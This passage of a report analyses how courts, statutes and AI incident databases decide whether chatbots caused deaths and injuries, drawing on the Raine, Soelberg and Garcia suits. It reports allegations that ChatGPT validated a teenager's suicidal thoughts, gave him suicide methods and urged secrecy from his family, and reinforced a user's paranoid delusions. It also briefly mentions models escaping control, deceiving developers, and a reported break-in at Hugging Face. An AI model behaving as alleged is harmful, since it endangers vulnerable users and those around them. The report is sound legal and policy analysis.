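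Plaintiffs must also establish a duty of care, even if they can prove causation. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with a pastor. But ChatGPT, unlike a pastor, is a product that a company designed and either tested or failed to test, which is one reason families prefer product liability claims.

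### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told it to stay in such conversations and give users space to feel heard. The parents also say the new model had a lasting memory, human-like mannerisms and a strong tendency to agree.

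Adam started using ChatGPT regularly that September for schoolwork and later told it about his anxiety and loneliness. His parents allege that it validated his darkest thoughts, presented itself as the only one who understood him, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules again in February 2025 by removing self-harm from its list of prohibited content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

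The parents therefore mainly claim that OpenAI's design decisions shaped months of replies, and that together these replies drew Adam away from people who might have helped and towards suicide. Nolo, a legal information site, quotes their claim that the company's lack of care was "a substantial factor in causing Adam's death".

The timing supports this story less than it might seem to. The rise in Adam's messages after February 2025 could reflect the new rules, a worsening of his condition, or both. By the family's own account, ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January, so the February change can't explain those replies. The May 2024 change might, and experts could test this by rerunning GPT-4o under the old and new instructions, if OpenAI has kept the model.

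OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued, in part, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had shown significant risk factors for several years before using it, including recurring suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also alleged misuse.

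The risk factors can support two arguments. The first is that they would have led to Adam's death at about the same time even without ChatGPT. That would defeat the claim under the but-for test, but a history of suicidal thoughts is far too weak to prove it, because most people with such thoughts don't die by suicide. The second is that he was unusually vulnerable. This does not help OpenAI much, because a negligent defendant in California must compensate an unusually susceptible person even if a healthier one would not have been injured. If Adam's earlier distress made ChatGPT's replies more dangerous to him, it was part of how they caused harm.

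The more than 100 times that OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help suggest an intervening choice, since he could have followed any of those directions. They also count against the claim that ChatGPT simply abandoned him. But their significance depends on what the other replies contained. By April he was allegedly having more than 300 chats a day, so 100 directions over several months may have been a small fraction of ChatGPT's replies. If other replies discouraged him from talking to his family, they could have undone the good advice. A doctor who tells a patient a hundred times to keep taking a medicine and then tells him to stop can still cause the harm that follows.

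The rule on suicide may give OpenAI a stronger version of this defence. Adam's parents accuse it of negligence and of selling a defective product, and neither claim requires them to allege that it wanted to distress him. OpenAI can therefore invoke the part of *Tate* under which a suicide supersedes negligence if the person could control the decision. The family can reply that the risk of suicide was what made the design careless, much as further abuse was the hazard in *Landeros*. Neither argument is obviously right. *Landeros* concerned injuries inflicted by other people, but it would be odd if a company that removed a safeguard against suicide could escape liability because a suicide occurred.

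OpenAI's misuse defence relies on Adam having broken its terms, which prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. TechSpot quotes the filing as attributing the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", to his misuse and unauthorised or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. Experiments on superseding suggest that this defence could persuade jurors, who tend to see one party as less of a cause when another has broken a rule. Under Californian law, however, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote instructions for conversations about suicide, so it will find it hard to argue that it did not foresee them.

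Less extreme misuse can still reduce the compensation, though jurors would have to judge Adam by what is reasonable for a 16-year-old. OpenAI also cites a term against relying on the chatbot as the only source of facts. That term seems more relevant to wrong medical answers than to this case, because Adam's parents complain mainly about the chatbot's encouragement.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* adds that the company questioned whether anyone could attribute the death to any "cause". As a general claim about suicide, this would undercut OpenAI's own argument, because it would also rule out misuse as a cause. But in court, uncertainty about causation hurts the family more, because they have the burden of proof.

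*OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (Asianet Newsable, 2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response disturbing and said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. If Edelson can prove this, the misuse defence fails, because Adam used ChatGPT only in ways its design encouraged.

The case may also depend on improvements that OpenAI made afterwards. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reported that, on the day the parents sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Later improvements can show that a safer design was possible, but not that it would have saved Adam. California courts don't let plaintiffs use such improvements to prove negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) they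 have allowed them as evidence in strict product liability claims.

### When someone else is killed

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his family also sued in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the federal complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was sane, told him that someone had put computer chips in his brain and warned him of assassination plots, some of them by people he knew. The family also alleges but-for causation, claiming that the murder-suicide would not otherwise have occurred.

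The two deaths followed the same conversations but raise different legal questions. His mother's death was a crime by another person, so the main issue is whether OpenAI could have foreseen violence of this kind. For his own death, the issue is whether he could control what he did, and his alleged delusions make his case fit the exception in *Tate* better than most of the other suicide cases do. One claim could therefore succeed and the other fail.

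The complaint describes the delusional world as one Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". OpenAI will presumably treat this as an admission that he was already ill. But a person can be ready to believe something without yet believing it, and his family can argue that he needed someone to confirm his suspicions before he acted on them.

ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. If the logs show this, she was a foreseeable victim in a way that strangers are not. The students and staff at Florida State University, where a gunman opened fire in April 2025, may have been more like strangers. A woman suing OpenAI over that shooting says ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning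 that could have prevented the attack.

That argument combines three issues. The first is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. The second is what it could have known from the messages, which affects both duty and legal cause. The third is factual cause, or whether a warning would have prevented the shooting, which depends on whom OpenAI would have told and what they would have done. The claim that ChatGPT *encouraged* the gunman requires a different comparison, between the replies he got and replies that discouraged him or refused to help. OpenAI might therefore still have to defend ChatGPT's replies even if it defeated the claim that it should have warned someone.

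The standard rule about crime also fits product claims poorly. In *Collins v. Navistar*, someone threw a lump of concrete through a truck's windscreen, injuring the driver. The driver's side blamed the windscreen's design. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have considered whether the maker could foresee someone taking advantage of the defect, because the thrower had not picked the truck for its windscreen. Soelberg's case looks different, since the alleged defect was a tendency to reinforce the beliefs that led to the violence. A court would still have to decide which test of foreseeability to use.

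### Following medical advice

A patient who follows bad medical advice does not intend to be harmed, so the rules about suicide and crime rarely apply. The dispute is mostly about factual cause, which is difficult to establish in medical cases.

Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her epilepsy drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The allegation treats the professional standard as a legal norm, but breaking a licensing rule doesn't establish causation. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, and New York's highest court held that she still had to show that the treatment itself was careless and had injured her. Wan's parents likewise have to show that reducing the drug contributed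 to her death, and that she would not have reduced it in the same way without ChatGPT. The first is complicated by the fact that this kind of death also occurs among people who take their medicine as prescribed.

In another suit, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He has to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and that earlier treatment would probably have made a difference. California courts don't compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery below 50%. If prompt care would have prevented the embolism in only 40% of such cases, he could lose even if he proved that the chatbot delayed him.

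### What courts have decided

The first case to get far was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

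This distinction affects which counterfactual matters. If the defect is a missing age check, Garcia had to show what would have happened with one, and criticizing the characters' remarks would not be enough. In the running example, the distinction would shift the focus from the wrong reply to the chatbot's release without testing.

The judge also let claims go forward against Google, whose alleged contribution was more remote. According to Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represented Garcia, she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant help to Character.AI's operations and actually knew of the dangers. But at this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Garcia did not have to prove that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and she won't have to in this case because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

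Other rulings have had even less to do with causation. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal Soelberg suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found too little overlap with the state court case to justify waiting for it.

Most of the state cases in California are now grouped in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined 12 suits in February, including those over Adam Raine and Soelberg's mother, and paused further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT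 is a product or a service. If OpenAI is right that it is a service, strict product liability would not apply and the families would depend more on negligence claims, where the rule on suicide weakens their case most.

There was no known ruling on causation in these cases, and no known trial date, by early December 2026.

| Causal question | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
| Can a defendant be liable for a suicide? | Yes in California, under the conditions in *Tate* |
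| Can a defendant be liable when someone else commits a crime? | Yes in California, if the crime was foreseeable |
| Did a chatbot contribute to a particular death or injury? | Undecided; judges have let such claims proceed |
| Did a chatbot user's suicide or crime supersede the company's conduct? | Undecided |
| Does breaking the terms of use reduce the company's liability? | Undecided |

Judges sometimes reject causation before trial. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-calling app FaceTime hit a family's car and killed their daughter. The family argued that Apple should have made the phone block the app while its owner was driving. California's Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. OpenAI can cite this case, but the families suing OpenAI say ChatGPT's own words influenced the user, while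 FaceTime did not persuade the driver to use it.

### How statutes change the question

Legislators can change who has to prove causation, or which causal arguments count. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does the first. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. An injured person normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume the link in two situations:

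- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that it is likely.

Suppose a patient proves that a chatbot was defective because it told people to stop taking prescribed medicines. If he fell ill after stopping one, the first presumption should help him, because illness is the typical result. The family of someone who died by suicide would find the presumption harder to use, because researchers have not established how often chatbots cause suicide.

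The company can rebut the presumption, perhaps with messages showing that the patient had thrown his tablets away before he asked the chatbot. When the evidence is close, the uncertainty now counts against the company instead of the patient. A pharmacist's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, but the patient's own carelessness can. Much will depend on how courts read the directive's recitals, which exclude information from the meaning of "product". A company could argue that a wrong medical answer is only information, and the patient could argue that giving such answers is a defect in the software.

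The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. In the running example, a court could have presumed that skipping the tests led to the wrong reply, though a thousand reruns might show that without the presumption. The man would still have had to prove that the reply made him stop, and there is much less evidence for that.

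California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore can't present its own chatbot as an intervening agent. That argument might otherwise persuade jurors, since people rate an AI as more causal when it chooses the means itself. The company can still argue that the chatbot did not contribute to the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 would therefore still allow OpenAI to make all of its main arguments in *Raine*.

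Another Californian law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide, including referring users at risk to crisis services. People injured as a result of a violation can sue. They can compare the chatbot's behaviour with that of a chatbot that followed the protocol, but they still have to show that following it would have made a difference.

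State governments can sometimes avoid the question of individual causation. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging suicide. Consumer protection laws generally let a state penalise deceptive claims without proving that they injured a particular person, so a state could win even if nobody can establish what would have happened to any one user without ChatGPT.

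## What incident databases and reporting rules mean by "caused by AI"

Someone has usually entered a chatbot case in a database long before a court rules on it. Researchers keep public databases of harms that involve AI, and lawmakers have begun to require companies to report the most serious ones. Whoever adds a case has to decide whether the AI was involved closely enough for it to count, and often also has to name a cause based on little more than a few news articles.

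### Six ways to word the link

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses some of the broadest wording. In its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury or property damage. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

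The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news reports and documents about particular events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", meaning it played an important role in the chain of events. They give editors a version of the but-for test: without the system, "would this specific harm probably have occurred in substantially the same way"? The system doesn't have to be the only or main cause. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify as an incident.

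The same database also codes incidents using a narrower definition from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an entity must have experienced a harm "directly linked to a consequence of the behavior of" an AI system. Not every incident in the database meets this definition.

MIT researchers designed their causal taxonomy for risks rather than past events. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks by entity (human or AI), intent and timing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the entity as "AI" when the risk is due to an AI system's decision or action, and as "human" when it is due to a human's. "Other" covers ambiguous cases. MIT now also uses a language model to apply these codes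 to reports in the AI Incident Database.

The European Union's AI Act, like the OECD, uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" to link an event to harm, but a "serious incident" must involve something like a death, serious harm to health or an infringement of fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction or other incident counts as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have happened without it. The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, not certainty, before companies report.

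This guidance covers only what the Act calls high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses such as marking exams and sorting CVs, but not general conversation. Reporting won't begin until December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. A chatbot that legally counts as a medical device would be high-risk, but under this article its maker would have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, not injuries.

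A general chatbot is more likely to fall under a separate reporting duty for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these makers have 10 days to report a death, or a reasonable suspicion that the model caused one, and 15 days to report serious harm to health. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office when its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

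California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much narrower. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight. The other kinds involve stolen models, loss of control and models that deceive their developers.

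### The man who stopped his medicine

Suppose the man in the running example ended up in hospital and his chatbot runs on a model large enough for the European and Californian rules to apply.

| Scheme | Is it an incident? | Who or what appears as the cause | What the record loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Yes | The AI system | How indirect the link was, and who else contributed |
| AI Incident Database | Yes by the definition, no by a strict but-for test | The chatbot as system, the company as developer and deployer | The pharmacist's lapse and the advice elsewhere |
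| CSET framework | Probably | The chatbot's behaviour | The decision to release it untested |
| MIT causal taxonomy | The taxonomy doesn't decide this | "AI" or "human" | Every contributor outside the chosen category |
| EU AI Act | Probably | The system, as its maker describes it | Whatever the maker leaves out |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody | The whole case |

The case meets the AI Incident Database's definition because the chatbot played an important role, but it fails the database's but-for test because the man would have found the same advice elsewhere. An editor would almost certainly include the case, since no newspaper would mention a search he never made. Learning more about the case would then be a reason to delete it, which is an odd result.

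The incident might still qualify if "in substantially the same way" covers the route to the harm as well as the harm itself, because being misled by a website is different from being misled by a chatbot. This reading is close to the modified HP definition, which lets us hold fixed the fact that the user never found the website.

The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" has a similar effect because it makes the timing of the harm matter. If the search would have taken him another day, he would have collapsed a day later, so this particular collapse would not have happened without the reply. But by the same reasoning, anything that changed the timing is a cause, such as a late bus that made him ask his question in the evening instead of the morning. And if he would have found the website within seconds, the phrase hardly helps to show that the reply caused the collapse.

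Whether the case counts under CSET's definition depends largely on what "directly" describes. The man stopped as a consequence of the chatbot's behaviour, and his illness is directly linked to his stopping, so the case fits the wording. A coder who required a direct link between the chatbot's reply and the illness would exclude the case.

SB 53 excludes the man's case for reasons unrelated to causation. The same reply could injure a thousand patients and still not be a critical safety incident, because the law's list of qualifying model behavior doesn't include bad medical advice. But the law does contain an unusual rule about backup causes. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot.

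This excuse is broader than the but-for test because it requires only that the information was available, not that anyone would have found it. It is narrower in that a developer can't point to another company's chatbot as the alternative source, so two developers whose models give the same dangerous help can't excuse themselves by citing each other's models.

### When the user hurts someone else

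Suppose a woman tells a chatbot for several weeks that her neighbour is spying on her, and it agrees every time. She attacks him, and he needs hospital treatment. She was suspicious before her first message, and the company denies that the replies made any difference.

Under the OECD definition, this is an incident if the replies contributed at all, even indirectly. An editor at the AI Incident Database would record the neighbour as the harmed party and the company as the developer. The editor might list the woman as the *deployer*, because Atherton and McGregor apply that term to anyone who intentionally used the system as well as to organisations that put it into service. She would then be in the same database field as a company that released an untested product. By the same rule, the man who stopped his medicine could be both the deployer and the harmed party.

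A coder using the MIT taxonomy would probably choose "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment". Those codes also fit a fraudster who makes a fake video of a politician, so they don't show that the chatbot agreed with the user for weeks. A coder who blamed the chatbot could choose "AI" and "unintentional" instead, but then the record would not show that a person had attacked someone on purpose.

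SB 53 doesn't cover the attack, but the EU's position is less clear. If authorities applied the draft guidance to chatbots, it would exclude incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Confiding a suspicion to a chatbot is hardly unexpected, but a company might say that nobody could expect an assault. The guidance illustrates indirect causation with two doctors, a lender and a recruiter who rely on an AI's output to make decisions about other people. It gives no example of a user who commits a crime or who is hurt by following the AI's advice.

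### What goes wrong in the fields

To fill in the MIT taxonomy's entity field, a coder has to single out one cause, and norms can influence that choice as they do when people pick out causes elsewhere. If coders came to regard bad medical advice as normal for chatbots and started choosing "human" for cases like the running example, the statistics would show fewer harms caused by AI even though the chatbots hadn't improved. Descriptions of the field also differ. Slattery and colleagues use it for the entity that *causes* a risk, while the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page describes the entity *responsible* for it. A coder could reasonably decide that a developer who could not have foreseen a harm caused it but was not responsible for it.

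Air accident investigators can record several causes for one accident instead of choosing among them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels, from the organisation's decisions down to the unsafe act itself. An investigator using a similar system could record the skipped tests at one level and the pharmacist's lapse at another.

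The timing field has the same weakness as the entity field. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2% of reported incidents as pre-deployment. Most people can be hurt by a chatbot only once it is available, so nearly every harm occurs after release, including those that better testing would have prevented. The low figure therefore doesn't show that mistakes before release hardly matter.

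The word "indirectly" has the opposite problem, because it excludes too little. If the chatbot had correctly told the man to ask his doctor, and he had gone looking for a more welcome answer and found one, a literal reader could still say that the chatbot's use indirectly led to his illness. The database would then count a correct reply against the system. The OECD leaves governments free to decide which incidents to cover, so they could set a limit. The Commission's exclusion of unexpected user errors is one attempt, though it requires judging what to expect from users.

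"Misuse" has several meanings, and each implies a judgment about the user. Atherton and McGregor reserve it for people who intentionally use AI to cause or facilitate harm. In the Commission's guidance, it can be an ordinary and foreseeable departure from the product's purpose. OpenAI, in its defence against Adam Raine's parents, used it partly to mean breaking the terms of use. Combining records that use all these meanings would put a distressed teenager in the same category as a swindler. The woman who attacked her neighbour is hard to classify even under the narrowest meaning, because she may have had no plan to hurt anyone when she began the conversation. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse and system failure as overlapping, so an editor can at least apply both labels to her case.

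Incident totals also combine allegations with findings. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" when a lawsuit is pending and to state a court's finding directly, a distinction readers can see in the titles but not in the totals. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that classifies events by what the majority of news articles about them indicate. If thirty newspapers repeat one press release from a family's lawyer, that majority reflects a single source. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a better arrangement, in which coders record known causes separately from potential or likely ones.

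### Whether coders agree

Causal fields are useful only if different people fill them in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared a language model's codes with the consensus of human experts on 10 incidents. The researchers picked one incident from each of seven kinds of risk and one more from each of the three most common kinds.

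Ten incidents are too few to establish much about a single field. If the model and the experts chose the same entity in eight of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reassuring only if the experts agree well, and we should least expect them to in cases with several contributors.

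Coders who use the CSET questionnaire on the AI Incident Database can answer "maybe" when a judgment is difficult. They also record whether tangible harm occurred before they consider whether an AI was involved, so they can agree about the harm even if they disagree about its cause.

### How drug safety grades a cause

Doctors have faced this problem for decades, because when a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the drug may not be the cause. Doctors are still encouraged to report their suspicions, and an assessor then grades how likely it is that the drug caused the illness. Many assessors use the categories of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO).

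| WHO-UMC category | What it roughly requires |
| --- | --- |
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a recognised reaction that improves when the patient stops the drug and, if necessary, returns when he takes it again |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to stopping, with other explanations unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could explain the event |
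| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | More information, which the assessor needs or is already examining |
| Unassessable | Too little information or contradictory information, with no way to get more |

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces this overall judgment with ten questions. The points for the answers sum to between −4 and 13. The scale classifies the drug as a definite cause at 9 or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less.

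Naranjo's team tested the scale with two physicians and four pharmacists, who each assessed 63 suspected reactions. Using only the words "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", pairs of assessors agreed on 38–63% of the cases. With the scale's questions, they agreed on 83–92%. Kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86. The improvement suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from weighing the same facts differently, though assessors can agree and still be wrong.

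Several of the questions apply well to chatbots. Assessors can check whether the harm followed the conversation, whether there are other explanations and whether similar cases are already known. They can also read the chat log, which is usually much better evidence of what the person was exposed to than a blood test is in a drug case.

The hardest part to apply to chatbots is stopping the exposure and then repeating it. Someone who has died can't stop using the chatbot and recover. A person whose delusions fade after he stops using it has often begun treatment in the same week, so it is hard to know which helped. Repeating the exposure would be unethical if the harm was serious, and often uninformative. The man now knows that the reassurance was false, so hearing it again would not affect him the same way. Investigators can replay the conversation with the system, but they can't recreate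 the user's original exposure.

Without a second exposure, a placebo, a blood test or a change of dose, the highest possible Naranjo total is 8. A single bad reply could therefore never count as a "definite" cause, so we would have to change the scale before using it.

The man's score also exposes a difficulty with backup causes. He gets 2 points because he fell ill after the reply and 1 because hospital tests confirmed the illness. Suppose all the other questions score 0 except the one about alternative causes that could have produced the harm on their own. Two assessors with the same facts could score that question differently. One might count the false advice elsewhere as such a cause and deduct 1 point, for a total of 2, which makes the reply a "possible" cause. The other might note that he never read that advice and add 2 points, for a total of 5, which makes the reply a "probable" cause.

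A drug also acts on the body without having to persuade anyone. The medical example has two links to grade, whether the reply led the man to stop and whether stopping made him ill. Drug-safety assessors already have methods for the second. Bowen Wan's death would probably be graded "possible" on that link, because her epilepsy alone could explain it. There could be much stronger evidence on the first link, whether ChatGPT led her to reduce the drug as she did. A single grade for the whole chain would not show which link is in doubt.

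### A proposed record

The format below is this report's own proposal, based on the theories and experiments on causation. No database uses it, and nobody has tested it. The coder lists each contribution and answers the same questions about all of them, instead of naming a cause. The table applies the format to the running example.

| Contribution | Compared with | Evidence about the alternative | Norm breached | Confidence that it contributed | Confidence that the harm depended on it |
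| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company released the chatbot untested | Testing it and fixing the errors first | Reruns of the original and a corrected version | A careful developer's standard of testing | High | Low |
| The chatbot said he could stop | Advice to ask his doctor | He stopped that evening, but his messages suggest he would have kept looking | A pharmacist's standard of advice | High | Low |
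| He stopped | Continuing as prescribed | Medical opinion on the effects of stopping | None known, since he believed the reply | High | High |
| The pharmacist did not check | Checking and calling him | Pharmacy records and how he responded to earlier warnings | A professional duty | High | High |

The last two columns separate two questions that the but-for test combines. A coder can record that the wrong reply was part of how the man came to harm and also that he would probably have come to harm without it. A court may care more about the second fact, while an engineer trying to fix the chatbot needs the first.

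Stating the comparison keeps people from arguing about different questions without realizing it. If a family compares the reply with a clear warning and the company compares it with silence, the coder enters the two comparisons on separate lines, and the confidence grades can differ. Giving norms their own column keeps a broken rule from raising someone's causal rating unnoticed, though the record still includes moral judgment.

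Each entry would also need a source and a status, such as alleged, admitted, disputed or found by a court. In the case of the woman who attacked her neighbour, the attack might be an established fact, while the claim that the chatbot's replies contributed to it would remain an allegation with a low grade. Her earlier suspicions would go under evidence about the alternative, since they bear on what she would have done if the chatbot had questioned her beliefs.

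Without a limit, the list would include omissions such as the sister's not ringing. One workable rule is to include an event only if a source alleges that it contributed or if someone had a duty to act differently. The coder then again relies on norms when deciding what to list, but other people can at least see the choice and challenge it.

### Detail or early warning

If a short entry takes 15 minutes and a full record like this takes two hours, a database with 1,000 new cases a year would need 250 hours of work for short entries and 2,000 hours, or a full-time job, for full ones. Atherton and McGregor ask for a description of about 500 characters, and for most cases a coder could not fill in much more without guessing. News articles rarely contain evidence about what would have happened otherwise. They also single out a cause, and a language model used to code them cheaply may copy the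 journalist's choice.

Databases also have good reason to include cases before anyone knows the cause, because a missed fault may go on injuring people, while a false alarm does little harm if it is easy to check. Suppose a database receives 40 reports of chatbots telling people to stop prescribed medicines, and the chatbot contributed in only 10 of them. A strict causal test might have excluded all 40, since few families could satisfy it at first. With the reports, a developer can ask its chatbot the same questions a thousand times and find the fault within a day.

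Near misses are worth including for the same reason. If the pharmacist had noticed the error and called the man in time, the case would still qualify for the AI Incident Database, because someone outside the system prevented the harm. Near misses are also easier to investigate, because the person at risk can explain what he was about to do.

Databases can include incidents broadly and still grade them carefully if they do the two at different stages. Editors could write short entries for every plausible incident, then complete the full record for deaths and for a random sample of the rest. A sample of 100 would take 200 hours and let researchers estimate how many of the short entries involve a real contribution from the AI. Until someone does this, the number of entries should not be quoted as the number of people AI has harmed. Atherton and McGregor already warn against treating their counts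 as safety rates.

Companies that file mandatory reports also have a reason to keep them short, since a list of norms they breached would help anyone suing them. California's form for critical safety incidents requires the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking what they wrote. The public will instead get an annual report, starting in January 2027.

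Preserving the evidence is the most valuable thing a company can do in the first few days. The European Commission's draft guidance is stronger on this than on causation. Before telling the authorities, a company may not change a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as by updating the software or modifying log files. A chatbot's maker should fix a dangerous fault at once, but it can keep a copy of the old version. Without that copy, nobody can rerun the conversation, and even the most careful coder will have little to enter under evidence about the alternative.
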